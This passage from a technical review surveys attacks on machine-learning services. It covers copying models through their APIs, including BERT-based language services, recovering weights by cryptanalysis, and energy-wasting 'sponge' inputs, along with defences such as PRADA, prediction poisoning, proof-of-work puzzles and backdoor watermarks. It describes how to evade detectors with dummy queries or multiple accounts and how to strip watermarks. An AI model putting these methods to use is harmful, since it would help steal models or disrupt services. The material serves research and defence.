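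Orekondy and colleagues estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API would cost as little as $30. The copy could also have a different architecture from the original. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* describes the attack as assuming that the API always returns the complete list of probabilities and that the thief can start from a large, published, pre-trained network. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports that changing the architecture did little harm as long as both victim and copy had started from such networks. Much of the copy's ability therefore came from pre-training, and the queries only had to teach it the victim's task.

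Two later attacks, MAZE and DFME, generated their queries with a second network instead of using public photographs. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), they needed millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needed thousands. They are therefore a worse choice for an attacker who can download ImageNet.

Language services soon proved to have the same weakness. BERT is a language model that Google published in 2018, and many companies built text services by training it further on a specific task, such as judging whether a review is favourable or finding the answer to a question in a passage. A thief could download the same BERT and start from it. Krishna and colleagues (2020) showed that BERT-based services could be copied even with nonsensical queries, by training the copy on the victim's answers. A question about a nonsense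 passage has no right answer, but the victim returns an answer anyway, and the copy learns to choose answers as the victim does.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested a detector on queries from four families of extraction attack, including the nonsense-query attack, with queries derived from Wikipedia text. When these queries made up only a small part of the traffic, they were among the harder ones to detect, because their meaning was close to that of ordinary customers' requests.

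### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

By 2020, researchers were using "extraction" both for building a model to practise attacks on, even one that misread a third of all digits, and for recovering a model's weights to nine decimal places. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2020) distinguished three goals: accuracy (giving correct answers), fidelity (agreeing with the victim) and functional equivalence (agreeing with the victim on every possible input).

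Accuracy figures say rather little about fidelity. If the victim is right on a share a of the test inputs and the surrogate on a share s, then

a + s − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − s|

The two models must agree on inputs that both classify correctly and disagree on inputs that only one classifies correctly. If the victim is 90% accurate and the surrogate is 89% accurate, fidelity, the share of inputs on which they agree, could be anywhere from 79% to 99%.

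Fidelity in turn depends on which inputs the defender uses to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on test data and on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible values. One of their copied decision trees, a spam classifier, matched the original on 100% of the random inputs but on only 87% of the real emails. Real emails are a small part of the possible inputs, and the errors were concentrated there. The small neural network copied with 1,112 queries matched its original more often on test data (98%) than on random inputs (94%).

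Someone selling a rival service needs only an accurate copy. An attacker using the copy to rehearse an attack needs fidelity, above all near the victim's decision boundary, where small changes to an input can change the output. Papernot and colleagues' results suggest that moderate fidelity can be enough if the attacker can tolerate some failures. If a fraudster has only one chance to get a payment past a detector, functional equivalence would help because the fraudster could search the copy for a payment that passes and be certain that the original would pass it too.

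Training on the victim's answers can almost never achieve functional equivalence. A neural network starts training from random weights, so two surrogates trained on the same answers will differ on some inputs, and at most one of them can match the victim there. More queries reduce these differences but do not remove them. To copy a network exactly, the attacker has to recover its parameters instead.

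### Reading the weights from the kinks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated copying a model as a codebreaking problem. A cryptanalyst who can have any chosen text encrypted tries to work out the secret key from the results. Similarly, an attacker can give a network any input and try to work out its weights from the outputs. Cipher designers aim mainly to resist such attacks, whereas neural network designers aim for accuracy, so there was no particular reason to expect the weights to stay hidden. Ciphers compute with whole numbers but networks use rounded decimals, which helps the defender a little because the attacker has to cope with small errors in every measurement.

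The attack applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and passes the result on if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. Its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink occurs where some neuron's sum passes through zero.

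A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this reveals the weights. Let the victim be

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) − 2 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4)

The attacker can query f but knows none of its parameters. The attacker holds x₂ at 0 and increases x₁. The output is constant at first, then rises with slope 3, then falls with slope −1. Extending the straight pieces until they cross shows that the kinks are at x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 2.

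Next, the attacker measures the slope along both input directions just before and just after each kink, by slightly changing one input at a time and dividing the change in the output by the change in that input.

| Kink | Slopes before | Slopes after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, −6) | (3, −6) |
| (2, 0) | (3, −6) | (−1, −8) | (−4, −2) |

Only one neuron switches at each kink, so the difference comes from that neuron alone and is proportional to its weights. The first difference is 3 times (1, −2) and the second is −2 times (2, 1), which are the weights in the formula. Each neuron's sum is zero at its kink, which gives the constants. For the first neuron, −1 + b = 0 gives b = 1, and for the second, 4 + b = 0 gives b = −4.

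The attacker can't tell how the factor 3 is divided between the weights going into the first neuron and the weight coming out of it, but doesn't need to know this to make a functionally equivalent copy. Doubling everything that goes into the neuron and halving what comes out, for example, leaves every output of the network unchanged.

The sign is a more serious problem, because a kink doesn't show on which side of it the neuron is active. In the example, the signs can be worked out because the output is flat to the left of −1, and it would slope there if either neuron were active. In a larger network the attacker may have to try the combinations of signs. There are 2^n of them for n neurons, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 10^30 for 100. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) later published an attack that avoids this exhaustive search and runs in polynomial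 time.

An attacker recovers a deeper network one layer at a time, starting with the first. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, they can calculate its output for any input and treat that output as the input to a network with one layer fewer. The attacker can tell kinks from different layers apart by the shape of the surfaces they form. The points where a first-layer neuron switches form a single flat surface through the whole input space, while those of a second-layer neuron form a surface that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer one.

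Later rounds are harder than the first because the attacker can no longer freely choose the inputs to the layer being recovered. The second layer receives the first layer's outputs, which are never negative, and many of them are zero for any given input. A first-layer neuron that outputs zero gives no information about the second-layer weights attached to it. The attacker therefore has to find several kinks of the same second-layer neuron, in places where different first-layer neurons are active, and combine the partial results. Any error in the recovered first-layer weights also carries over into every later measurement.

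### Labels only, and the distance to language models

Measuring a slope requires numerical outputs with many digits. If an API returns only labels, an attacker can instead study the boundary between two labels. Where a ReLU network switches from "cat" to "dog", the scores for the two labels are equal, and since both scores are piecewise linear, the boundary consists of flat pieces. It bends wherever it crosses the surface at which a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can find points on the boundary by line search, then measure the angle of the flat pieces on both sides of a bend to learn something about that neuron's weights. An angle shows the direction of a slope but not its size, so one bend isn't enough to determine the weights, though two bends caused by the same neuron in different places usually are.

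Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues used labels alone in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* ("hard-label" is the usual term for an API that returns no scores). Whether the number of steps really stays polynomial is in dispute. Ito, Miura and Todo challenged the claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*

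By 2026 researchers were also removing the other assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) targets models whose layout the attacker doesn't know, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Kurian and Aysu had proposed Train to Defend, a training method they called the first defence against this family of attacks. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack on it.

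The attack is still far from working on large language models. It depends on changing an input by very small amounts, which a person typing text can't do because there is nothing between one token and the next. Size is another obstacle. Each number an API returns gives the attacker at most one equation, so copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take at least 7 billion replies of ten numbers each, and many chat services return only text.

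A third difficulty is that many language models use smooth functions in place of ReLUs, which leaves no sharp kinks to find, and their attention layers, which weigh the tokens of a text against one another, aren't piecewise linear. This difficulty now looks weaker, because cryptanalysts have begun to develop attacks on both. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented an extraction of networks with non-linear activations at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, and Wang, Lei and colleagues have published one for softmax attention, the kind that language models use. Outsiders have recovered only the last layer of production language models, using ordinary linear algebra.

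## Early defences against copying, 2018–2022

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tried four ways to protect models from copying. They looked for queries that seemed intended to copy a model, altered the model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy, charged more for suspicious queries, and marked models so that owners could recognise copies. Most of the experiments protected image classifiers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a 2022 survey, found no comprehensive comparison of the defences. The published success rates come from different attacks and datasets, so they don't show which method was best.

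### Detecting the queries

Because Papernot and colleagues' attack changes every pixel by the same step, each new image lies at a nearly fixed distance from an earlier one. For a 784-pixel image of a digit and a step of 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, or slightly less if some pixels are already fully black or white. Ordinary users' images aren't spaced so regularly, and *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) used this difference to detect attacks.

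PRADA measures the distance from each new query to the same client's nearest stored query with the same label. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve and lower if they don't. Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a bell curve, so distances between legitimate queries should too. PRADA raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold that the owner set using legitimate traffic.

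On a digit classifier, PRADA caught Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, the threshold that avoided all false alarms missed one of the researchers' own attacks, because its larger steps happened to produce natural-looking distances between queries. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms when a simulated self-driving car sent successive pictures of a sign it was approaching. PRADA also had to store 1 to 30 megabytes for a client who sent 6,000 queries.

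A thief who knows the method can add dummy queries that fill in the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes about three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. They called this a lower bound because they had calculated only the distances needed, and several simple ways of making real images at those distances had failed. Using several accounts is much easier. PRADA examines each client separately and doesn't run its test on the first 100 queries, so a thief who needs 1,600 could send 100 from each of 16 accounts without being tested.

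Knockoff Nets didn't need extra accounts to avoid detection by PRADA, because it sends real photographs, which have no fixed step between them. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable for detecting the attack.

Detectors for language models still look for patterns across many queries, though PRADA's test is no longer the best. Liu and colleagues adapted it for their 2026 detector study, where it flagged 77.8% of batches containing only attack queries and 7.3% of honest batches. A newer test that compares the meaning of queries with past traffic flagged 100% and 0.3% respectively.

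### Making the answers worse to learn from

Tramèr and colleagues had already found that rounding the probabilities did little to protect most models. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, tested the extreme case of returning only the top label. Against their own Knockoff Nets attack with 50,000 queries, this reduced the copy's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on a simple ten-class set of photographs. The largest reduction was 23.4 points, for a classifier of 200 bird species.

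They proposed changing the probabilities deliberately instead. An honest user reads the answer, but a thief also trains on it, and training adjusts a network's weights w in a direction that depends on the answer. If the victim returns probabilities y_k for an image x, the thief's network F moves in the direction

u = Σ_k y_k · ∇_w log F_k(x; w)

The owner wants to return probabilities that turn this direction as far as possible from the true one. The method tries each class in turn, finds the one whose direction makes the largest angle with u, and mixes it into the answer:

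ỹ = (1 − α) · y + α · y*

Here y* gives that class a probability of 1, and α is the largest value that keeps the total change within a chosen limit. The owner can't see the thief's network, so the method calculates the directions on a stand-in network with random weights.

Suppose the true answer is 0.70 cat, 0.20 dog and 0.10 horse, and the method picks horse. With α = 0.2, the user receives 0.56 cat, 0.16 dog and 0.28 horse, and the top label is still right. With α = 0.4, the user receives 0.42, 0.12 and 0.46, and the top label wrongly changes to horse.

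Prediction poisoning reduced the Knockoff copy's accuracy on digits from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the owner's model lost less than one point. On the bird classifier, the copy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the owner's model lost about two points. The defence probably harms the thief more than the customers because the owner's model is less confident on the thief's unfamiliar images, so a change of the same size flips more of their labels.

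These figures understate the harm to customers who use the probabilities. To bring the digit copy below 80%, the method changed the probabilities in each answer by a total of 0.95 out of a possible 2, which moved almost half the probability to other labels. A clinic that sends uncertain cases to a doctor, for example, could no longer tell which cases were uncertain.

The best countermeasure Orekondy and colleagues found against the defence was for the attacker to discard the probabilities and train on the top label alone. Against a version of the defence that never changed the top label, the attacker recovered up to the full accuracy of a copy made from an undefended model. A version that sometimes changed the top label still lowered the copy's accuracy by 9 points, but it also gave some honest users wrong labels.

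The idea persists in a different form. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers ten defences, three of which alter a language model's answers so that a student model learns less from them.

### Making suspicious queries expensive

A model's owner can leave its answers unchanged but require users to do extra computation to get them. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, required users to solve a puzzle before they could read each prediction. Computer scientists had proposed such puzzles in the 1990s to discourage junk email.

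The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer has to find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with k zeros. A hash function turns any text into random-looking bits. There is no known shortcut for finding a suitable ending, so the search takes 2^k attempts on average, or about a thousand for 10 zeros and a million for 20. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

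To set the puzzle difficulty k, the owner trains up to 250 models on the private training data and has them vote on each query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about the data, while a split vote counts as a larger leak. The server keeps a running total of this leakage for each user and compares it with the total expected of an ordinary user after the same number of queries. The work needed to solve the puzzles grows exponentially with the difference between the two totals.

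Dziedzic and colleagues obtained these times on a classifier of small photographs:

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds |
| Thief with photographs of other things (Knockoff Nets) | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 86,185 seconds |
| Thief with photographs of the right kind | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds |

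The thief using the Knockoff attack needed almost 24 hours instead of eight minutes. The thief with photographs like the training data needed 24% more time, about the same increase as for an ordinary user, and got a better copy (91.7% accuracy against 87.8%). The defence therefore penalises unusual data more than theft. Dziedzic and colleagues simulated honest users with images like those in the training data, but a real customer with unusual images could face the same delays as a thief.

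They also tested attackers who knew the defence and chose queries that the models would agree on. Those queries required less computation, but in most cases the copy was worse. Against a thief with many accounts, they suggested setting each puzzle's difficulty by the individual query rather than by the user's running total, but left testing this to future work. Even where the defence worked, a day of computing on an ordinary processor is a small obstacle to stealing a valuable model, and a thief can spread the puzzles over several machines. None of the ten defences that Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared in 2026 uses proof of work.

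### Proving ownership afterwards

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem of customers who buy a model and then pass it on. Its method uses a backdoor as a watermark. The owner picks secret images, called triggers, assigns each one a wrong label and trains the model to give those labels. If a suspicious model appears later, the owner sends it the triggers and counts how many of its outputs match the assigned labels.

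The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the triggers, so that nobody can invent them after seeing the suspect model. The commitment hides the triggers from others and prevents the owner from changing them. Adi and colleagues reported that the method had no noticeable effect on the model's ordinary accuracy.

Suppose the model has ten classes and the owner has 20 triggers. Adi and colleagues assume that a model labels an image at random if it has no true label, so an independent model matches each secret label with probability 0.1 and would be expected to match two of the 20. The probability of 10 or more matches is

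P(X ≥ 10) = Σ_{k=10}^{20} C(20, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(20−k) ≈ 0.000007

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 20. That is about 7 in a million, but the figure depends on several assumptions:

- The probability really is 0.1. Separately trained networks may see the same thing in a strange image. If they match each label with probability 0.3, 10 or more matches occur 4.8% of the time. An owner should measure this rate on models known to be independent.
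- The triggers are independent of one another. Twenty versions of one picture are closer to a single test than to 20.
- The owner fixed the triggers before seeing the suspect. An independent model will match about 20 labels out of 200 by chance, and a dishonest accuser could present only those.
- The owner tests few models. After 10,000 innocent ones, the chance of at least one false match is about 7%.

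A thief can attack the watermark by fine-tuning, which means training the stolen model a little further. The new data contains no triggers to reinforce the secret labels, so the model may forget them while still doing its ordinary task well. The thief doesn't have to remove every match, because if only 5 of 20 remain, chance alone would produce at least that many about 4% of the time, which makes them weak evidence of copying. Adi and colleagues reported that their watermark withstood a range of attempts to remove it, but others later developed stronger attacks, including one in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020).

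*How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) points out that someone who copies the model through its API may escape the watermark without trying. The copy learns only from the thief's own queries, which are unlikely to include the secret trigger images. Jia and colleagues (2021) designed entangled watermarks to solve this. They train the model to use the same internal features for triggers and ordinary inputs, so that a copy that learns the task also tends to learn the watermark, and removing the watermark makes the copy less accurate.

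Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no triggers and doesn't change the model, so it doesn't affect honest users. A network usually separates its training examples from other classes more clearly than it separates new ones, and a copy can inherit some of this difference. The owner tests whether a suspected copy responds differently to the owner's private training examples than to similar examples the owner never used. The test could wrongly flag an innocent competitor's model if it was trained on similar data.

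A dishonest accuser could prepare adversarial examples that also fool other models, commit to them as "triggers" and then claim ownership of models that other people trained independently. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because the accuser did choose the images in advance. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024) is about such accusations. A judge could guard against them by running the same triggers on several unrelated models and rejecting the claim if those match too.

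All ownership tests need access to the suspect model. Dziedzic and colleagues note that an owner therefore cannot test a copy that the thief keeps private, perhaps to rehearse attacks on the original. Watermarks and ownership tests are still used for language models, but in a benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the watermarks often did not transfer to the copy, and the one test of a model's origin that they tried was unreliable.

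### Why a useful answer also teaches

*Exploring Connections between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2020) compares a thief to an active learner, an algorithm that chooses which examples to have labelled. The comparison leads to a general argument against defences that alter the model's answers. Customers pay for correct labels on realistic inputs, and the owner has already shown that the task can be learned from examples. A thief with enough realistic inputs can therefore train a model for the same task on any answers that are good enough for customers.

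Random errors don't change this much. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the wrong one 10% of the time. If the errors are fresh on every request, the thief can ask three times and take the majority, which is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the same input always gets the same wrong answer, the thief needs more inputs instead. In standard learning theory, the number of examples required grows roughly as

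1 / (1 − 2ρ)²

where ρ is the error rate. With ρ = 0.1 the thief needs about 1.6 times as many examples, and with ρ = 0.3 about six times as many. The owner would have to spoil three answers in ten for every customer to make theft six times as expensive.

The argument shows that random errors can't prevent copying unless they also ruin the service. It doesn't cover the number of queries a copy takes, which for a large model may be more than a thief can afford. It also assumes that the thief has the same kind of inputs as the customers. Prediction poisoning does most of its damage on unfamiliar inputs, so it can still hinder a thief who has only those. *Model Privacy* (2025) proposes comparing how well such defences protect a model only at the same utility loss, which is the average difference between the altered and the original answers to an honest user's queries.

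The argument also doesn't cover defences that leave the answers unchanged. For example, checking customers' identities before opening an account doesn't make any answer less useful, and it would make it harder for attackers to evade PRADA by spreading queries over many accounts.

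## Inputs that waste computation, 2020–2023

An attacker can disrupt a service by flooding it with requests, but a limit on requests per user stops much of that. In 2020 researchers began to study valid requests of ordinary size that make a model do far more work than usual. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Sponge Examples* that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system.

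### Why inputs of the same size differ in cost

A plain image classifier performs the same number of multiplications on every image. A translation model doesn't, because it generates one token at a time until it produces an end marker. If each pass costs a fixed amount a, plus an amount b for every earlier token that the model takes into account, then translating n_in tokens into n_out tokens costs roughly

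cost ≈ n_out · (a + b · (n_in + n_out/2))

Doubling the length of a short output roughly doubles the computation needed to generate it, while for very long outputs the computation grows with the square of the length.

An attacker can raise both n_in and n_out without sending a longer text. Translation models usually represent common words as single tokens and split rare ones into pieces. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens. One typing error raises that to seven, and a string of the same length with punctuation between the letters takes 16.

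Optimisations can also make some inputs use more energy than others. ReLU neurons often output zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a measurement that, on average, 44% of a network's operations involve zeros. An input that activates more neurons reduces the saving. This matters only on hardware that skips zeros, and *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) generally don't.

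An attacker who defeats an optimisation can at most cancel the computation it saved. An attack on a text generator can waste more, because the generator can keep producing text until it reaches the length limit its owner has set.

### Searching for sponge examples

Shumailov and colleagues called their inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. They found these inputs with a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of random sentences and measures how much energy each one takes to process. The tenth that take the most energy become parents. The algorithm joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and repeats the process with the new sentences.

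A white-box attacker uses the operations inside the network to estimate how much computation an input needs. A black-box attacker measures the response time or the energy used. Shumailov and colleagues also considered a "blind" attacker, who can't test anything on the target and has to send sponge examples found on another model.

The table gives some of their white-box results on a GPU, as multiples of the figures for natural text of the same length.

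| Task | Input length | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 15 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| The same | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |

In "Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks", sponge examples raised GPU energy use more than twentyfold in only four of the 13 language tests, and by a factor of 2.2 or less in six. The abstract nonetheless says that they "frequently" raise energy and latency by a factor of 30. On the pronoun task, random text already used 13.5 times the normal energy, so an attacker hardly needed to search for sponge examples.

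Blind attacks, which reuse inputs found on another model, were much weaker. Sponge examples found on one English–German model raised its GPU energy use 41-fold, but raised that of three other translation models only 1.8- to 2.8-fold.

Sponge images barely affected image classifiers, using 1–3% more energy than natural images on a simulated chip that skips zeros. The difference was too small to measure reliably on a GPU. On ResNet-18, a common network, natural photographs already used 87% of the energy that the chip would need without zero-skipping, so even a perfect attack could add only about 15%. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) later presented simpler attacks that produced equally wasteful images in a fraction of the computing time.

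### The test on a live translation service

Shumailov and colleagues ran the black-box search on Microsoft Azure's translator with 50-character inputs, guided only by response times. Over four runs of 50 rounds each, the slowest replies took up to 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for natural text, and some translations were thousands of characters long. They sent about 200,000 queries in all.

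The factor of 6,000 compares the worst case with an average that is suspiciously low, since the researchers' own GPU took more than 50 milliseconds to translate an ordinary sentence. Azure may have had faster hardware or cached its answers to common sentences. Inputs that had been slow often became fast in later rounds, which the researchers attributed to caching. The 6-second delay is therefore more informative than the ratio. The researchers sent one input at a time and didn't try to slow the service for other customers, so the test shows how long a single request can take, but not whether an attacker could have caused an outage.

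The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft, and together they added sponge examples to MITRE's catalogue of attacks. Translation systems were vulnerable because the length of their output depends on the input, a weakness that later attacks on large language models also exploited.

### Keeping a network from stopping early

A multi-exit network has small classifiers, or exits, at several depths. It stops at the first exit whose confidence is high enough, so easy images need only part of the network. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) measured how well a network uses its exits. Their score, efficacy, is the area under a curve that plots the share of images that have exited against the share of the network's full computation. A score near 1 means that nearly every image exits almost at once, and 0 means that every image goes through the whole network.

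Most ordinary adversarial examples don't slow such a network much, because they produce a wrong answer with high confidence and the network still stops early. One attack even raised efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85. Hong and colleagues therefore aimed for uncertainty. Their attack, DeepSloth, looks for a small change v to an image x that minimises

Σ_i L(F_i(x + v), u)

where F_i is the output of exit i, u gives every class the same probability, and L measures how far apart the two are. No exit then reaches the confidence needed to stop. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

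On a ten-class image classifier, DeepSloth cut efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01 and accuracy from 89% to 13%. Someone would soon notice such a fall in accuracy, but another version of the attack kept accuracy at 81% while cutting efficacy to 0.02.

The delay matters most if a small device runs the first part of the network and sends difficult images to a server. In one such arrangement, the device normally sent 5% of images and the average delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack it sent 96%, and the delay rose to about 11 milliseconds, roughly a twentyfold increase. On a harder dataset the device already sent 67% of images, so the delay rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds. (The paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times appears to compare the added delay with the 2 milliseconds that the attacker spent on each image.)

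Preparing an image took more computation than the victim wasted on it, so the attack makes little sense as a way to run up a computing bill. A single reusable pattern avoids this per-image computation, but it lowered efficacy by only 3–21%. The attacker also needs to alter the victim's images, for example by compromising a camera.

Hong and colleagues tried training the network on attacked images. Its efficacy under attack rose to between 0.32 and 0.44, but its accuracy on normal images fell from 89% to about 72%. They suggested that defenders might instead flag users whose images pass the early exits unusually often.

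### Flooding an object detector

An object detector such as YOLO draws boxes around the cars and people in an image. It generates a fixed number of candidate boxes and discards those with low confidence. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes any others that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that are left. If no boxes overlap, each round removes only one, and n boxes require

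(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

comparisons. That is 3,160 for 80 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, computed a single noise pattern that fills any frame with thousands of tiny phantom objects. They call the worst-case running time factorial, but the sum above is quadratic, and Gu and colleagues describe it in roughly the same way. On driving images, the strongest pattern raised the number of boxes from about 80 to 19,200 and the suppression time from 2.2 to 37.1 milliseconds. The time rose much less than the number of comparisons, presumably because a GPU can make many at once.

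On video, the same pattern raised the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds and cut the frame rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. But it also hid most of the real objects, and the detector still found only 18% of them on the driving images. With a milder pattern, the detector still found 77% of the objects, and processing time rose by 45%.

Shapira and colleagues added the noise digitally and left physical attacks to future work. A pattern made for one version of YOLO had no effect on two others, but one computed on all three versions slowed them all. *Overload* (2023) attacked the same step on small edge devices and also did not study black-box attackers.

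Some newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression. *TrackFlood* (2026) finds that flooding them instead overloads the tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame. The tracker's latency rose by a factor of up to 2.2 in crowded scenes.

### Planting the inefficiency during training

Cinà and colleagues moved the attack to the training stage, so that a model would waste energy on ordinary inputs. They call this sponge poisoning. Their attacker is a contractor who trains a network for the victim, or someone who controls a few of the updates when several parties train a model together. The victim tests the finished model's accuracy before accepting it. The attacker therefore minimises

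Σ_D L − λ · Σ_P E

Here L is the usual training error over the dataset D, P is a small part of D, E estimates the number of active neurons, and λ sets the strength of the attack. A neuron with output φ contributes φ²/(φ² + σ) to E. With σ = 0.0001, an output of 0 contributes nothing and an output of 0.1 contributes 0.99, so the attacker gains more from making many neurons slightly active than from making a few very active. Cinà and colleagues also tried the measure from the original sponge attack, which gives more weight to large outputs. Using that measure hardly raised energy use, and in one case accuracy fell from 77% to 19%.

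With the new measure, the stronger version of the attack raised energy use by 22–57% on a simulated chip that skips zeros. Accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points, and it sometimes rose. Tampering with 5% of the training updates worked about as well as tampering with 15%.

The 57% increase is much smaller than the thirtyfold increase for translation, but it applies to normal use for as long as the victim keeps the model. A device that spent its whole battery on running the network would process only 64% as many images per charge.

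The victim can continue training with the sign of λ reversed, which rewards inactive neurons. This removed much of the extra energy use in most of the tests, but Cinà and colleagues found that a full repair took as much computation as training a new model. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) reports that pruning, or deleting some of a network's weights or neurons, also reduced energy use and latency, with some loss of accuracy. Attackers don't necessarily need to control training. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes SkipSponge, which produces a similar effect by changing the weights of a finished model.

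### Cut-offs on time and energy

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence. Before releasing a model, the owner measures how much time or energy natural inputs need and sets a limit. If an input exceeds the limit, the system stops processing and returns an error. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists the same defence.

A lower limit c reduces the harm from each hostile input but rejects more honest ones. If an attacker sends q requests per second and each machine handles one request at a time, the attacker can occupy at most q · c machines. The share of honest requests rejected is P(C > c), where C is the time an honest request needs. Suppose that C has a median of 0.1 seconds and a long tail of slower requests (a log-normal distribution with a spread of 0.7), and that the attacker sends ten requests per second:

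| Limit | Honest requests rejected | Machines the attacker can occupy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 16% | 2 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.1% | 5 |
| 1 second | 0.05% | 10 |
| None, with 6-second hostile inputs | 0% | 60 |

In this example, a limit of 1 second removes five sixths of the attacker's load and rejects one honest request in 2,000. A limit of 0.2 seconds rejects far more customers, and those customers may share a trait, such as long messages or names that the model splits into many tokens. An adaptive attacker can still send inputs that finish just under the limit, so the owner also needs to limit the number of requests.

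Cut-offs don't work well against sponge poisoning, because the attack makes ordinary inputs use more energy, and an owner who bases the limit on measurements of the poisoned model will set it too high. It is also hard to choose a limit in advance, since clean models differ widely in how much energy they use. Cinà and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the limit can reduce λ to stay below it.

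The limit has to apply before the expensive step. Gu and colleagues distinguish limiting the work that enters a stage from limiting the results that leave it. A detector that returns at most 100 boxes may still have compared 19,200 boxes, whereas a detector that admits only 1,000 boxes to non-maximum suppression makes at most about 500,000 comparisons.

An error message is tolerable in a translation service. Shumailov and colleagues also expect a cut-off to be enough against many attacks meant to drain a battery. In a vehicle, though, a missing answer can be as dangerous as a late one. Shapira and colleagues warn that interrupting the detector every few frames would itself achieve the attacker's goal, and that capping the number of candidate boxes could make the detector less accurate.

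Removing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a camera delivers 40 frames per second and the detector processes 16. If the system queues every frame, then after one second it is processing an image that is 0.6 seconds old, and after ten seconds the image is 6 seconds old. A car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres in 0.6 seconds. Dropping frames prevents the backlog but leaves longer gaps between observations.

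Shumailov and colleagues therefore recommend designing real-time systems for their worst-case load, with a fallback for missed deadlines. They cite draft safety standards under which a confused self-driving car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver. That is safer than continuing to drive using old images, but an attacker who can trigger the fallback can stop the car.

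## Recovering hidden parts of production language models, 2024–2026

The attacks that recovered small neural networks exactly don't work on large language models, so in 2024 two research teams worked backwards from the output. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models and the width of that layer in three more.

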